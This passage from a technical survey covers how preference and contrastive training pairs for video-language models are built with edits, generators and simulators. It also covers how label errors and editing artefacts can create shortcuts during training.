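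Creating rejected clips with a crop and a changed frame rate brought the VideoHallucer score to 53.8, the same as the standard combination, even though a slight crop and a new frame rate leave the answers to most questions unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rejected clips work by making the answer false. Either these alterations change more than their descriptions suggest, or some of the gain comes from a general preference for intact clips. All six combinations scored between 52.6 and 53.8, so chance may explain their order, but it doesn't explain why the seemingly harmless ones help at all.

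### Exchanging the soundtrack

For clips with sound, a developer can make a pair by changing only the audio or only the video. Baid and colleagues give the example of a police car passing to the sound of birdsong, which can be paired with the same video with a siren. A question about what can be heard has a different answer for each version.

The pair yields both types of preference. The model should prefer "birds are singing" to "a siren is blaring" when given the birdsong version, and should prefer the birdsong soundtrack to the siren when given the answer "birds are singing". For a question about what is visible, the two versions form a label-preserving pair, which can teach the model not to let the sound change its answer.

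Swapping soundtracks changes the answer more reliably than shuffling frames does, but it can still produce false rejections. If the clip shows a barking dog and the replacement soundtrack comes from another clip with a dog, both soundtracks may contain barking. Traffic, wind and music are in the background of so many scenes that a random swap will sometimes leave the answer true. Developers can reduce this risk by using sound labels to choose the replacement. Some mismatches are also easy to detect, such as speech that doesn't match a speaker's lips.

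### Keeping the clip and writing a wrong answer

A developer can also create an answer-side preference by leaving the clip unchanged and producing a wrong answer to it. In the comparison above, Ding and colleagues built theirs from the model's answers to altered clips. GPT-4o rated each answer against the correct one on a five-point scale. Answers rated above 4 became preferred alternatives, and those rated below 3 became rejected ones. They used the altered clips only to provoke mistakes, not in training.

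Kulkarni and Fazli (2025), in *VideoPASTA*, aimed for particular mistakes. They took 3,000 ActivityNet videos and had a large open model, InternVL2.5-38B, write questions of three kinds. The wrong answers then had to break one of three things:

- *Space.* The answer describes a partly hidden object as fully visible, or puts things in the wrong place.
- *Time.* The answer merges separate events, or has them happen at once when one followed the other.
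- *Continuity across the video.* The answer announces "a new red car" when the same car has returned from another angle.

The model to be trained wrote both answers. For the preferred answer, it received densely sampled frames, nominally 32 per second. For the rejected one, it received one frame per second and a version of the question that steered it towards the intended mistake. The training item combined both answers with the original question. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared the two answers as text and removed pairs in which the rejected answer merely rephrased the preferred one. Of about 90,000 candidate pairs, 7,020 remained.

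Kulkarni and Fazli trained four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on these pairs. They compared the results with training on the preferred answers alone and with two earlier preference datasets: LLaVA-Hound, which has 17,000 pairs made with GPT-4V, and TPO, which has up to 10,000 pairs about time. Averaging their results over seven general video benchmarks gives the following changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

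| Model | Preferred answers only | LLaVA-Hound | TPO | VideoPASTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | +0.3 | −2.0 | +1.2 | +2.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | +0.1 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +2.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | +0.2 | −1.7 | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.4 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

The gains are consistent, and Qwen2.5-VL, which started with the best average, gained least. The largest gain on LongVideoBench is uncertain, because *VideoPASTA* gives 3.8 points in its abstract and 5.2 in its results, but the difference hardly affects the averages. Training on the preferred answers alone did very little, so the wrong answers must have supplied most of the signal. This isn't very surprising, since the model itself generated the preferred answers and presumably already assigned them high probability.

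It is less clear whether the three kinds of mistake explain VideoPASTA's advantage over the older datasets. Its answers came from the model being trained, so the wrong ones were mistakes that model could make, while LLaVA-Hound's pairs came from elsewhere. A model may learn more from its own mistakes, whatever they are about, and the comparison does not separate this effect from the effect of the three kinds of mistake.

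The main weakness of this route is that the filtering step doesn't use the video. Qwen2.5-32B can detect that two answers contradict each other, but it can't determine which is true. If the model that generated the preferred answer misinterpreted the clip, training on the pair rewards an error. Training also used at most 32 frames per video, so a preferred answer written from denser frames may describe details missing from the training input. Such a pair would reward the model for making claims without evidence, which is close to the habit that training was supposed to remove.

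Even with perfect labels, a model may be able to pick out the preferred answer from the text alone, as in POVID, because the misleading questions can give the wrong answers a recognisable style. The benchmarks in the table can't rule this out, because ordinary accuracy also rises when a model gets better at recognising implausible answers. To address this, a developer needs a second clip for which the rejected answer is correct.

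### The action nobody filmed

Real footage often can't supply that second clip. Suppose a developer has a clip of a cook stirring a pan and wants one of the same cook lifting the pan at the same stove. Another excerpt from the recording would keep the cook and the stove, but the cook may never lift the pan. Searching by caption, as Momeni did, can find somebody lifting a pan, but most likely a different cook in a different kitchen. Cropping, shuffling and reversing only rearrange what the camera recorded.

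The shortage is worst for the most important combinations, those that break a spurious correlation, because footage of them is rare by definition. If only ten of a hundred kitchen clips show lifting, those ten may all come from different kitchens, and there is no reason to expect a close match for any of them. A developer who needs many such clips must pay people to act them out or make them artificially.

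## Building pairs with image and video generators

A developer who has no clip of the cook lifting the pan can generate one. Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into a picture or clip through a series of small corrections guided by text, a picture or both. Diffusion-based image editors change an existing picture according to an instruction, such as "put a lid on the pan."

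A developer can use these tools to generate the whole missing clip from a written caption, make several clips from one still frame, or alter a real clip. These methods differ mainly in how much the two clips in a pair share.

### Turning wrong captions into clips

Many datasets for training models to match videos with text contain wrong captions. In VideoCon, each real video has a correct caption and a wrong one, which a language model wrote by altering the correct one. This creates a new language prior. The words "sombrero", "marshmallow" and "bland" appear only in the wrong captions, so a model can learn, without using the video, to reject any caption that mentions a sombrero.

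In 2025, Zanella, Mancini and colleagues, in *Can Text-to-Video Generation help Video-Language Alignment?*, tried to fix this by making a video for each wrong caption. They used three open text-to-video generators: CogVideoX, LaVie and VideoCrafter2. They then trained a model to judge whether a caption describes a video. Its score for a video V and a caption t is the share of "Yes" in the combined probability of "Yes" and "No":

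f(V, t) = p(Yes | V, t) / (p(Yes | V, t) + p(No | V, t))

A real video and its generated counterpart give four training items. For one of their examples, the target answers are as follows.

| | "a man talks about his plate of tacos" | the same, "while wearing a sombrero" |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | yes | no |
| Generated video | no | yes |

Rejecting every sombrero no longer works, because the caption that mentions one is now correct for the generated video.

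They trained mPLUG-Owl, an open seven-billion-parameter model, with and without the generated videos. Three of their tests depend heavily on time. In SSv2-Temporal and SSv2-Events, the model ranks videos by how well they match a description and is scored by mean average precision (out of 100), which is higher when the right videos are nearer the top. ATP-Hard consists of NExT-QA questions about causes and the order of events. The last column shows how well the model separates correct captions from wrong ones on VideoCon's machine-written test captions, where guessing would score 50.

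| Generated videos | SSv2-Temporal | SSv2-Events | ATP-Hard | VideoCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.00 | 10.37 | 35.46 | 88.39 |
| CogVideoX | 11.76 | 8.79 | 35.30 | 83.93 |
| LaVie | 14.26 | 10.80 | 34.82 | 85.26 |
| VideoCrafter2 | 13.80 | 10.27 | 35.79 | 85.82 |

No generator improved all three time-dependent tests, and CogVideoX made all three worse. The drop on VideoCon is larger, but it may partly reflect the loss of a spurious shortcut. VideoCon's test captions resemble the training captions, so a model could do well there by recognising wrong captions from their wording. The model would lose that advantage once some of those captions became correct.

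Zanella and colleagues also trained on one kind of caption change at a time. Changed actions helped most, raising the SSv2-Temporal score to an average of 15.04 across the three generators. On both ranking tests, training on any one of the seven kinds worked better than training on all seven together. This may be partly because all seven together included too many generated videos, since a single kind supplies only a fraction of them.

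### Weighting the generated clips

Zanella and colleagues suspected that many of the generated videos did not show what their captions described. To check, they took four frames from each video, asked three image-and-text models whether each frame showed the caption, and averaged the probabilities of "yes" into a score s. They calculated this score for the wrong caption t′, from which a generator had made the video V′, and for the original caption t. The weight of the video in training is the difference between the two scores, or zero if the difference is negative:

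w = max(0, s(V′, t′) − s(V′, t))

A video that scores 0.7 for its own caption and 0.5 for the original gets a weight of 0.2. A video that scores higher for the original caption than for its own has no influence on training.

The difference averaged 0.15 when the wrong caption changed an object or an attribute, 0.09 when it changed an action, −0.03 when it reversed the order of events, and −0.05 when it added a detail. Zanella and colleagues infer from the negative values that the generators handled the last two kinds of caption badly, but even a perfect generator would probably score close to zero on both.

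In the taco example, both captions are true of the generated video, because a man who talks about his tacos while wearing a sombrero is still talking about his tacos. The "no" in the second row of the table above is therefore a false rejection. Any wrong caption that only adds a detail has this problem. For reversed events, the problem is in the measurement. The three models judge each frame separately, and a video of someone sitting down and then waving contains much the same frames as one of someone waving and then sitting down. The weights therefore remove many of the videos that could teach a model about order. When Zanella and colleagues trained on reversed captions alone, without weights, all three time-dependent scores rose, although the scores on VideoCon's human-written captions fell by about a point.

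The weights nevertheless worked well. With CogVideoX, a fixed weight of 1 gave 12.54 on SSv2-Temporal. Keeping only the videos that matched their own caption better gave 14.17, and weighting by the difference gave 17.32. But the differences have a mean of only 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.17 over all videos. If they are roughly bell-shaped, the average weight is about 0.1. A comparison with a fixed weight of 0.1 would show how much of the gain comes from choosing good videos and how much from reducing the influence of all generated videos.

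These scores also reflect a second addition to training, meant to stop the model from relying on visual differences between real and generated video. Suppose the captions are "A child, together with mom is playing ball in the living room" and the same sentence with "chess" instead of "ball". Masking the word that differs leaves a vaguer caption that is true of both videos. The model then learns to rank the three captions for each video, with the video's own caption first, the vaguer one second and the other video's last. This makes the model focus on the ball and the chess set, and it improved scores on two of the three time-dependent tests.

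With both additions, training with videos from any of the three generators beat training without generated videos on all three tests. CogVideoX went from worst to best, with scores of 17.32, 12.54 and 37.31. However, mPLUG-Owl had scored 37.96 on ATP-Hard before any training on VideoCon, so on that test the generated videos only recovered most of what the model had lost through that training. On a second model, Video-LLaVA, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

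Even a video that matches its caption is only a loose counterpart to the other video in the pair. The generator receives only the caption, so it produces a different child, mother and living room, and the two videos share little beyond what the caption specifies.

### Making several clips from one frame

The clips in *CounterVid* share much more, because Poppi and colleagues started all the clips of a scene from the same real still frame and generated the rest. To choose that frame, they took captioned videos shorter than ten seconds and used SigLIP to find the frame that best matched the caption. They first compared two frames per second to find the best part of the video, then twelve per second within that part. For each frame, they averaged the scores of its left, centre and right portions so that the framing would matter less.

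Poppi and colleagues illustrate their instructions for the editing step with a chosen frame that shows a man holding a ceramic mug at a wooden desk, with light coming from a window on the left.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, receives the frame and the original caption and proposes several things that could happen next. In the paper's example, the man spills coffee from the mug onto the desk. He might also wave with his free hand or turn towards the window. Claude then removes any action that involves something not visible, is physically impossible, doesn't suit the scene or is too similar to another action.

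Next, Claude turns each action into an instruction for Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image editor. The instruction describes only the visible result. For the spill, Claude asks for a fresh puddle spreading from the mug's rim over the wood, with highlights that match the light from the window. It also asks the editor to keep the man, his pose, the mug and the camera the same. The editor returns a picture of the scene after the action.

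Claude compares this picture with the original frame. If the edit has failed, Claude describes the fault and writes a new instruction. The new instruction must differ from all the failed ones in at least two respects, such as the opening verb and the part of the scene it describes. The process stops after five failed attempts. Human reviewers later found some clips in which the intended action does not happen.

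The last tool is Wan2.2, an open image-to-video model. It receives the original frame, the edited frame and the description of the action, and fills in the motion between the two frames. The resulting clip has 49 frames and lasts about three seconds. Poppi and colleagues repeat this for each action to get three clips that begin with the same frame, one of the man spilling coffee, one of him waving and one of him turning to the window.

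### The finished pairs

Poppi and colleagues combine the clips of a scene into pairs about actions and pairs about order. The mug scene could give the following four pairs, among others.

| Subject | Type | What stays fixed | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Answer-side | the spilling clip | "He spills coffee" | "He waves" |
| Action | Video-side | "He spills coffee" | the spilling clip | the waving clip |
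| Order | Answer-side | a video that joins spilling, waving and turning | "He spills coffee, waves, then turns" | "He waves, spills coffee, then turns" |
| Order | Video-side | "He spills coffee, waves, then turns" | the clips joined in that order | the clips joined in another order |

The model answers some questions with a free description and others with a yes or no. Some action questions require choosing from a list, and some order questions require putting a list in sequence. *CounterVid* contains 26,167 training pairs, 12,919 about actions and 13,248 about order. Of these, 70% are video-side and 30% are answer-side. Poppi and colleagues set aside another 2,910 items for testing and kept all items with the same starting frame in the same set.

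The action pairs work well against a model that guesses from the desk and the mug, but less well against one that relies on a single frame, because each clip ends with a picture of the result. A puddle in the last frame is enough to show that coffee has spilled. The rules for proposing actions add to this weakness by excluding opening and closing the same door as too similar, although a model would need to follow the direction of the movement to tell them apart.

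A model can't resolve the order pairs from a single frame. Every clip begins with the original frame, so the puddle on the desk has vanished when the man starts to wave. The joined video is a series of separate takes, and no order is more natural than another. This is useful for a controlled exercise because a model can't use its language prior to guess the order, but it also means that these pairs contain no chains of cause and effect, such as a man spilling coffee and then wiping it up.

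The whole collection took about 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and $60 in Claude fees, or about seven minutes of computing and a quarter of a cent per pair. Poppi and colleagues used at most three A100 processors, so the work would have taken about six weeks with all three running constantly. They saved time by using accelerated versions of the editor and video generator that need only four correction steps.

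Reusing clips also keeps the cost down. Five clips of one scene can form ten pairs, and a developer can join all five in 120 orders. But the additional pairs contain no new scenery or actions, so 26,167 pairs built from reused clips are less varied than the same number built from new clips.

Using Claude as a filter costs little, but it affects which clips are kept. Poppi and colleagues had two open models repeat 5,000 of Claude's decisions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B agreed with Claude in 93.6% of cases and InternVL3-14B in 76.3%. A collection filtered by InternVL3 could therefore differ noticeably, although the agreement rates do not show which model was right.

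### Editing a real clip

*Taming Hallucinations* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DualityForge, a system for making pairs in which one clip shows something that common sense rules out, such as an object vanishing mid-scene. Such footage is scarce, and a model that overlooks the event can't write reliable questions about it. DualityForge avoids both problems by planning the event before creating it. The plan guides the editing software, and a language model then uses it to write about the result.

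They collected 97,924 real clips from two public sources, Pexels and OpenVid, and altered them in three ways.

| Type of anomaly | What changes | How | Edited clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | colour, contrast, brightness or sharpness | ordinary image-processing software alters the frame, a region or one object for part of the clip | 27,353 |
| Semantic | an object disappears, turns into another or looks wrong | a model picks the object, software marks its outline, and the video editor VACE changes that area | 21,069 |
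| Commonsense | an event breaks a physical law or has the wrong cause, or a material or body behaves impossibly | for most of these, a model plans the event, an image editor changes one frame, and VACE generates the motion between the two pictures | 86,746 |

For semantic anomalies, several models vote on whether the edit succeeded. For commonsense anomalies, they check the edited frame before VACE produces the clip.

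The visual and semantic edits leave the rest of the clip largely intact. If VACE removes a cup from a table, the people around the table keep moving as they did. For the commonsense edits, which make up 64% of the total, VACE receives an original frame and its edited version and generates what happens between them, much as Wan2.2 does for *CounterVid*. The result shares a frame with the real clip but may not have the same motion.

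### Writing questions from the edit plan

After the edit, a language model writes a detailed caption for the clip. It receives sampled frames with a red box around the altered area, along with the type of anomaly and its start and end times. It is instructed not to mention the box. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then write questions and answers from the clip and the caption. The questions must not hint at anything strange, because a question such as "What impossible thing happens to the cup?" would give the event away.

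For the training items with one question and two answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro works from the captions of the original and edited clips and from the editing instruction. In the example in its prompt, a man places a cake on a table and lights the candles in the original clip. In the edited clip, he leaves the candles unlit. The shared question is what he does with the cake after placing it on the table, and both clips have the same four options:

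- He lights the candles.
- He leaves the cake as it is.
- He cuts the cake.
- He puts the cake back in the oven.

The first option is correct for the original clip and the second for the edited one. The other two are plausible but wrong for both, so a model can't eliminate them without using the video.

This works only if the edit succeeded. If the candles still burn in the edited clip, the question generated from the plan has a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem in their first round of 200,000 questions for 80,000 videos. The questions that the trained model never answered correctly came mostly from failed edits with no visible change. They used that model to remove about 30% of the items, including low-quality videos, before building the final collection.

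The filter is practical, but it can't distinguish a failed edit from a successful one that the model doesn't detect. It has therefore probably removed some of the most useful pairs, since the data is meant to teach models to detect events they miss.

The final collection, DualityVidQA, has about 104,000 items for fine-tuning (further training on questions with correct answers) and 40,000 for reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for answering correctly. Most of its clips last two to six seconds. The reinforcement learning items form 20,000 pairs, with the same question for both clips in a pair. The fine-tuning items come from 25,000 pairs of original and edited clips, but each clip has its own questions.

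Writing separate questions for real and edited clips can create new patterns in the text. In the fine-tuning data, 86% of the questions about a change in an attribute belong to edited clips, while 70% of the requests to describe a scene belong to real ones, so a model could learn to expect an anomaly from the type of question. The question writers also have instructions to include "The video is normal" as a wrong option in multiple-choice questions about anomalies, and a model may learn to avoid that option. Neither problem affects the shared questions in the same way, because their wording and options are the same for both clips.

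Huang and colleagues report that making the 135,168 edited clips took around 40,000 GPU-hours, or about 18 GPU-minutes per clip. The two training sets need at most 45,000 of these clips, which works out to nearly one GPU-hour per clip used.

For the test set, Huang and colleagues sampled about 2,000 pairs, and six people filtered and corrected the questions until 600 pairs remained. Some of the discarded pairs may have been correct but unsuitable.

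### Choosing a tool for each pair

PriorPair, a small collection, combines manual editing with video generation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Priors to Perception* that collecting whatever mistakes a video generator makes gives a developer little control over which physical events the data cover, so they listed eight categories first and then made clips for each.

Experts select a clip of a single physical interaction and decide what should happen differently in its counterpart. A model describes the original clip, and the experts delete invented details and explanations, such as "falling due to gravity", leaving only visible facts. To make the counterpart, an expert can reverse cause and effect by reordering the existing frames, or make a ball vanish by masking it and using software to fill in the background. To change a ball's path or an object's shape, the expert writes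 a detailed prompt for a video generator such as Kling. Three experts independently review each finished pair, partly to look for visual clues that could reveal which clip was altered.

About three-quarters of the pairs contrast a possible event with an impossible one. In the rest, both clips are possible, but the expected event happens in only one. The other shows, for example, a ball rolling past a row of dominoes without touching them, or a hammer striking a pane of glass without breaking it.

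These pairs are closer to the kitchen example than most of DualityVidQA. Lifting a pan is physically possible but less common than stirring. A model trained on vanishing cups may learn to look for impossible events, which would not help it much when an ordinary but less likely event happens. A model trained on the domino pairs has to check whether the ball touches the dominoes.

The drawback is that PriorPair is small, with 828 pairs, 660 of them for training. Zhao and colleagues attribute its size to the cost of expert checking.

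### Simulated scenes

A simulator gives a developer more control than any of these tools. The developer builds a scene, runs it twice with one change and renders both versions as video. If the change moves a ball's path slightly to the left, the ball hits the dominoes in one clip and misses them in the other. The lighting and camera are the same in both clips, and so are the dominoes until the ball arrives. The simulator also records every contact between objects, so nobody has to judge from the video whether the ball touched anything.

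Zhao and colleagues use the rendered scenes of IntPhys2 to test models trained on PriorPair. Rendering varied scenes for training is difficult because, unlike balls and blocks, a cook's hands, hot oil and a crowded kitchen each take considerable work to model. The clips may also look so unlike real footage that what a model learns from them does not transfer to it.

### One synthetic clip or two

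The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the two clips share | Real or synthetic | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a wrong caption | what the unchanged words describe | one real, one synthetic | one generated video per caption |
| *CounterVid* | the first frame | both synthetic | about 3,000 A100-hours and $60 for 26,167 pairs |
| DualityForge | everything outside the edited area, or one frame | one real, one edited or generated | about 40,000 H20-hours for 135,168 edited clips |
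| PriorPair | the scene, as closely as experts can match it | one original, one edited or generated | expert work on each of 828 pairs |
| Simulator | everything except the chosen change and its effects | both synthetic | building the scenes |

The GPU-hours are only roughly comparable, because the H20 has about half the raw computing power of the A100. The number of clips each method uses matters more. *CounterVid* uses each clip in several pairs, whereas DualityForge pairs each edited clip only with its original.

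When a pair contains one real clip and one altered clip, a model can learn to tell them apart by traces of the editing. In the cake example, the usual answer is correct for the real clip and the less usual one for the edited clip. If most pairs follow this pattern, a model can give the unusual answer when it detects an unnatural edge or a flicker, and the usual answer otherwise. It would then answer correctly for both clips without checking the candles. PriorPair's questions about physical possibility follow this pattern without exception, because the altered clip is always the impossible one.

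*CounterVid* gives a model much less opportunity to choose an answer by detecting synthetic video, because both clips come from the same generator, and the spilling clip is preferred for "He spills coffee" and rejected for "He waves". However, the pairs contain no real motion. If Wan2.2 always makes liquids move in the same unnatural way, a model may learn to recognise that movement instead of a real spill.

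A developer who starts from real clips could reduce the difference by running the original through the same editing software with an instruction that doesn't change the answer. In the cake example, the software could change the colour of the tablecloth in both clips and put out the candles in only one. Both clips would then carry traces of editing, but each pair would need an extra edit, which could also fail.

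## Wrong labels and artefacts in the pairs

Each step in making a pair can fail. If a clip is marked as preferred for "He spills coffee" but shows no coffee spilling, its label is wrong, and training rewards a false answer. A pair with correct labels can still contain an artefact, a trace of editing, generation or corruption that reveals which clip was altered. The model can then use the artefact to pick the preferred clip, without comparing the answer with what the clip shows.

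### An audit of CounterVid

Poppi and colleagues drew 300 of their 2,910 test items and had ten people review each one. The reviewers judged the label and rated the picture quality separately, so that a low-quality clip with a correct label would not count as an error. The table gives their label judgements in percent.

| Type of question | Items | Correct | Ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
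| Free description | 108 | 86.9 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| Yes or no | 103 | 88.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Choice from a list | 46 | 95.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Putting actions in order | 43 | 81.1 | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| All | 300 | 87.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These percentages must be shares of individual judgements, because 2.7% of 46 items would be 1.2 items. Some of the "wrong" votes may therefore be reviewers' mistakes. Ordering questions did worst, probably because one bad clip can spoil a whole sequence.

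Poppi and colleagues then examined 46 items flagged for a doubtful label, poor picture quality or both. In 39 of them, the intended action did not happen. For example, one clip should show a sheet of graph paper sliding, but the paper does not move. Eighteen items had visible generation faults, such as an animal whose anatomy changes, and 11 had actions that viewers could not tell apart. Some items had more than one of these problems.

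Those 39 items are 13% of the sample, more than twice the share of "wrong" judgements. Some reviewers must have rated a clip with a missing action as ambiguous or correct, so 5.4% is probably a low estimate of the error rate. Such failures are also likely to remain in the data, because Claude checks the edited still picture before Wan2.2 generates the motion, and only a safety filter screens the finished clip.

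For video-side preferences, which make up most of the collection, the reviewers compared the answer only with the preferred clip. The audit therefore could not detect false rejections, such as a waving clip in which the coffee also spills. These are probably rare in the action pairs, because even if the man doesn't wave, the clip is still a correct rejection for "He spills coffee" as long as he spills nothing.

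The order pairs are more vulnerable. Suppose a video is meant to show spilling, waving and turning in that order, but the spill doesn't happen. The viewer sees only waving and then turning, as they would in two of the five other possible orders. If the pipeline picks one of those two as the rejected video, the model has to prefer one of two videos that differ only in when three uneventful seconds occur.

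### How wrong labels limit training

The effect of random label errors on DPO follows from its loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss for a pair is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) and m is the margin. The margin measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred alternative over the rejected one than a frozen copy of the model does. It is a difference of log probabilities multiplied by a constant β. If every label is correct, a larger margin always reduces the loss.

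Now suppose that a share e of the pairs, chosen at random, have their labels reversed, and that the model can't recognise which ones. The average loss and its slope are

L(m) = −(1 − e) ln σ(m) − e ln σ(−m)

dL/dm = σ(m) − (1 − e)

The slope is zero when σ(m) = 1 − e, so the margin with the lowest loss is

m* = ln((1 − e)/e)

With e = 0.054, this is about 2.86. At that margin, each reversed pair affects the model's update 17.5 times as strongly as a correct pair, but there are 17.5 times as many correct pairs, so the opposing effects cancel. A higher margin would increase the loss.

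Poppi and colleagues set β to 0.7. Training should multiply the odds of the preferred alternative by exp(margin/β).

| Share of reversed labels | Best margin | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | about 710 |
| 5.4% | 2.86 | about 60 |
| 12.2% | 1.97 | about 17 |
| 30% | 0.85 | about 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |

The third row counts every ambiguous judgement in the audit as a reversed label. Even then, the remaining signal is strong enough for the kitchen example. If a model gives "stirring" a probability of 0.9 and "lifting" 0.1 for the lifting clip, the ratio between them must change more than ninefold for the model to prefer the correct answer. That change is possible with 12.2% of labels reversed, but not with 30%.

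Errors that follow a pattern do more damage. If all the reversed labels were in one recognisable tenth of the pairs, such as those about sliding flat objects, 54% of that tenth would be wrong. The best margin there would be −0.16, so the model would learn a slight preference for the wrong alternative.

A missing action also differs somewhat from a reversed label. For the clip of the motionless graph paper, the preferred answer, "the paper slides", is false, but the rejected answer is probably false too. Training on this pair teaches the model to report the action that the scene suggests even when nothing happens, which is the habit the pairs should correct. The formula also assumes that the model can't memorise individual pairs, but Poppi and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, which gave the model some opportunity to do so.

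### Rejecting whatever looks altered

If every rejected clip is a cropped or noisy copy of the preferred one, a model can satisfy all these video-side preferences by lowering the probability of any answer whenever the input looks damaged. It doesn't have to compare the answer with the clip, so it can treat "stirring" and "lifting" alike. This rule has no effect on undamaged clips, so the model may answer those as it did before training, even though the training loss has fallen.

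Wu and colleagues made this argument in February 2025 about methods that create the rejected image by cropping or adding noise. They extended it to edited images, which a model can reject by their visual style if the original is always preferred. Their remedy is a symmetric loss, in which each image is preferred for its own description. They did not measure whether models trained on damaged images use the damage as a cue.

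A similar problem arises in counting objects. *LGCount* (2026) trains a model to produce a density map, an image whose values add up to the number of objects named in the prompt. Naming an absent object and requiring an empty map is one way to make the model use the prompt. But the model can then learn only to choose between an empty map and the map it would produce without the prompt. Images containing two kinds of objects prevent this, because each prompt requires a different map. The easiest way to make such images is to join two photographs, but this leaves a visible seam that helps to predict the correct map. *LGCount* therefore also uses generated images in which both kinds of objects share one scene, with the same lighting and background.

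Generating everything removes the seam but may leave other cues. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that artefacts may act as shortcuts in *CounterVid*. They think artefacts are unlikely to explain all their results, because they checked the quality of the clips and the trained models also improved on most tests from other sources. The quality ratings are weak evidence, since a model may detect traces that people overlook. The tests from other sources are more convincing, because learning a quirk of Wan2.2 should help little on clips that Wan2.2 did not make.

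The content of generated examples can also create a shortcut, even when the images look realistic. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that adds signs of disease to chest X-rays, developed because diagnostic models were using any abnormality as evidence for others. Training on a mix of real and generated X-rays removed this shortcut but introduced a slight opposite one, in which one abnormality counted as evidence against others, because each generated image contained only one.

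### Wrong captions that give themselves away

Text can contain artefacts too. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which a model must choose between a correct caption for an image and a slightly altered one. Software had usually made the wrong captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, which produced sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse."

Two models that received no image scored the captions, one for plausibility and the other for grammar. Choosing the higher-scoring caption beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten test tasks. Models trained to reject lower-scoring captions could therefore appear to understand images better after learning to recognise clumsy sentences.

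Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement test in three steps. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible wrong captions. People then removed those that were still true of the image, as can happen when "girl" replaces "child". Finally, software balanced the remaining clues. It calculated how much more plausible and how much more grammatical each correct caption was than its wrong counterpart, placed the items on a grid by these two differences, and discarded some until opposite cells held equal numbers. The correct caption was then more plausible by a given amount about as often as the wrong one was.

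The balancing covers only the two measured clues, and it discards data. On the resulting 7,512 items, training on wrong captions brought much smaller gains than on the older tests. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure's three steps as infeasible at the scale of its own test and instead replaces single elements of each caption.

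A fluent wrong caption can still teach a model to reject altered text in general. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) tested this by adding reworded captions that were still true. Ordinary CLIP's performance fell by 12.9%, while that of versions trained on wrong captions fell by up to 38.7%. People scored 99%. The larger drop is consistent with those versions having partly learned to treat a change of wording as a sign of falsehood. Training on both false and true rewordings reduced the problem, much as label-preserving pairs can for images.

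### A video model that learned to reject generated clips

The clearest evidence that a video model can learn to use generation traces comes from research on retrieval models, which rank videos by how well they match a caption. In *Generative Ghost*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real test videos from MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos, and generated counterparts with two open tools, OpenSora and CogVideoX.

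Some retrieval models already favoured generated clips. InternVideo put the right clip first for 40.6% of captions when searching only real videos and 40.2% when searching only clips generated by CogVideoX. When Gao and colleagues mixed the two libraries, it put the right real clip first for 19.6% of captions and the right generated clip first for 27.6%. With OpenSora clips generated from text, however, InternVideo more often put the real clip first.

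To counter the bias towards generated clips, they trained InternVideo to score each real video above its generated counterpart for the same caption. They used MSR-VTT's 9,000 training videos and their OpenSora counterparts. The real clip is always the preferred one in a pair, although both clips should match the caption. The table shows how the trained model ranked the generated clips.

| Generated clips | Right clip first, generated only | Right clip first, mixed library | Median rank, generated only | Median rank, mixed library |
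|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSora, from text | 41.5% | 0% | 2 | 224 |
| OpenSora, from text and a real frame | 35.3% | 0% | 3 | 247 |
| CogVideoX, from text | 37.1% | 0% | 3 | 99.5 |

The model easily found the right generated clip when no real videos were present, so it still recognised what the generated clips showed. When the library also contained real videos, it never ranked the right generated clip first, while its results for real videos hardly changed. It had learned to lower the score of generated clips whatever their content.

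The model also gave lower scores to CogVideoX clips, though the effect was weaker. It hadn't been trained on any of these clips, so the cue can't be unique to OpenSora. Both tools produce short clips of about four to six seconds, so the cue may be length or the amount of movement rather than a flaw in the picture. InternVideo is a retrieval model and doesn't write answers. A video-language model trained on pairs with the same imbalance could plausibly learn the same rule, but this experiment doesn't test that.

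### Screening pairs before training

Wu and colleagues built MVC, a training set of over 11,000 image pairs, by using two encoders to filter existing collections of edited images. They kept a pair if its two images scored above 0.7 for similarity on SigLIP, which excludes images of unrelated subjects, and below 0.5 on DINOv2, which removes many failed edits where nothing changed. Li, Im and Fazli combined the same kinds of encoder for *VidHalluc*.

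The filter doesn't use the captions, so it can't check whether the images differ in the way the captions describe. An edit that leaves the named object unchanged but garbles the background also lowers the DINOv2 score and may pass, while a clean change to one small object may fail. So the filter removes some wrongly labelled pairs but may favour pairs with conspicuous artefacts.

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, training on MVC improved LLaVA-Next-Interleave by an average of 8.59% across nine measures, while training on the same number of unprocessed pairs improved it by 6.83%. The unprocessed pairs lacked both the filtering and GPT-4o's rewritten captions, so the filter's own contribution is unknown. Their figures show that without the processing, results fell on four of the nine measures, rose on three and did not change on two, although they write that results fell on most tests.

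Developers can also have several models vote on each edit, as Huang and colleagues do for some of their edits. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote helps much less. A small movement that none of the models can detect will pass regardless of how many vote.

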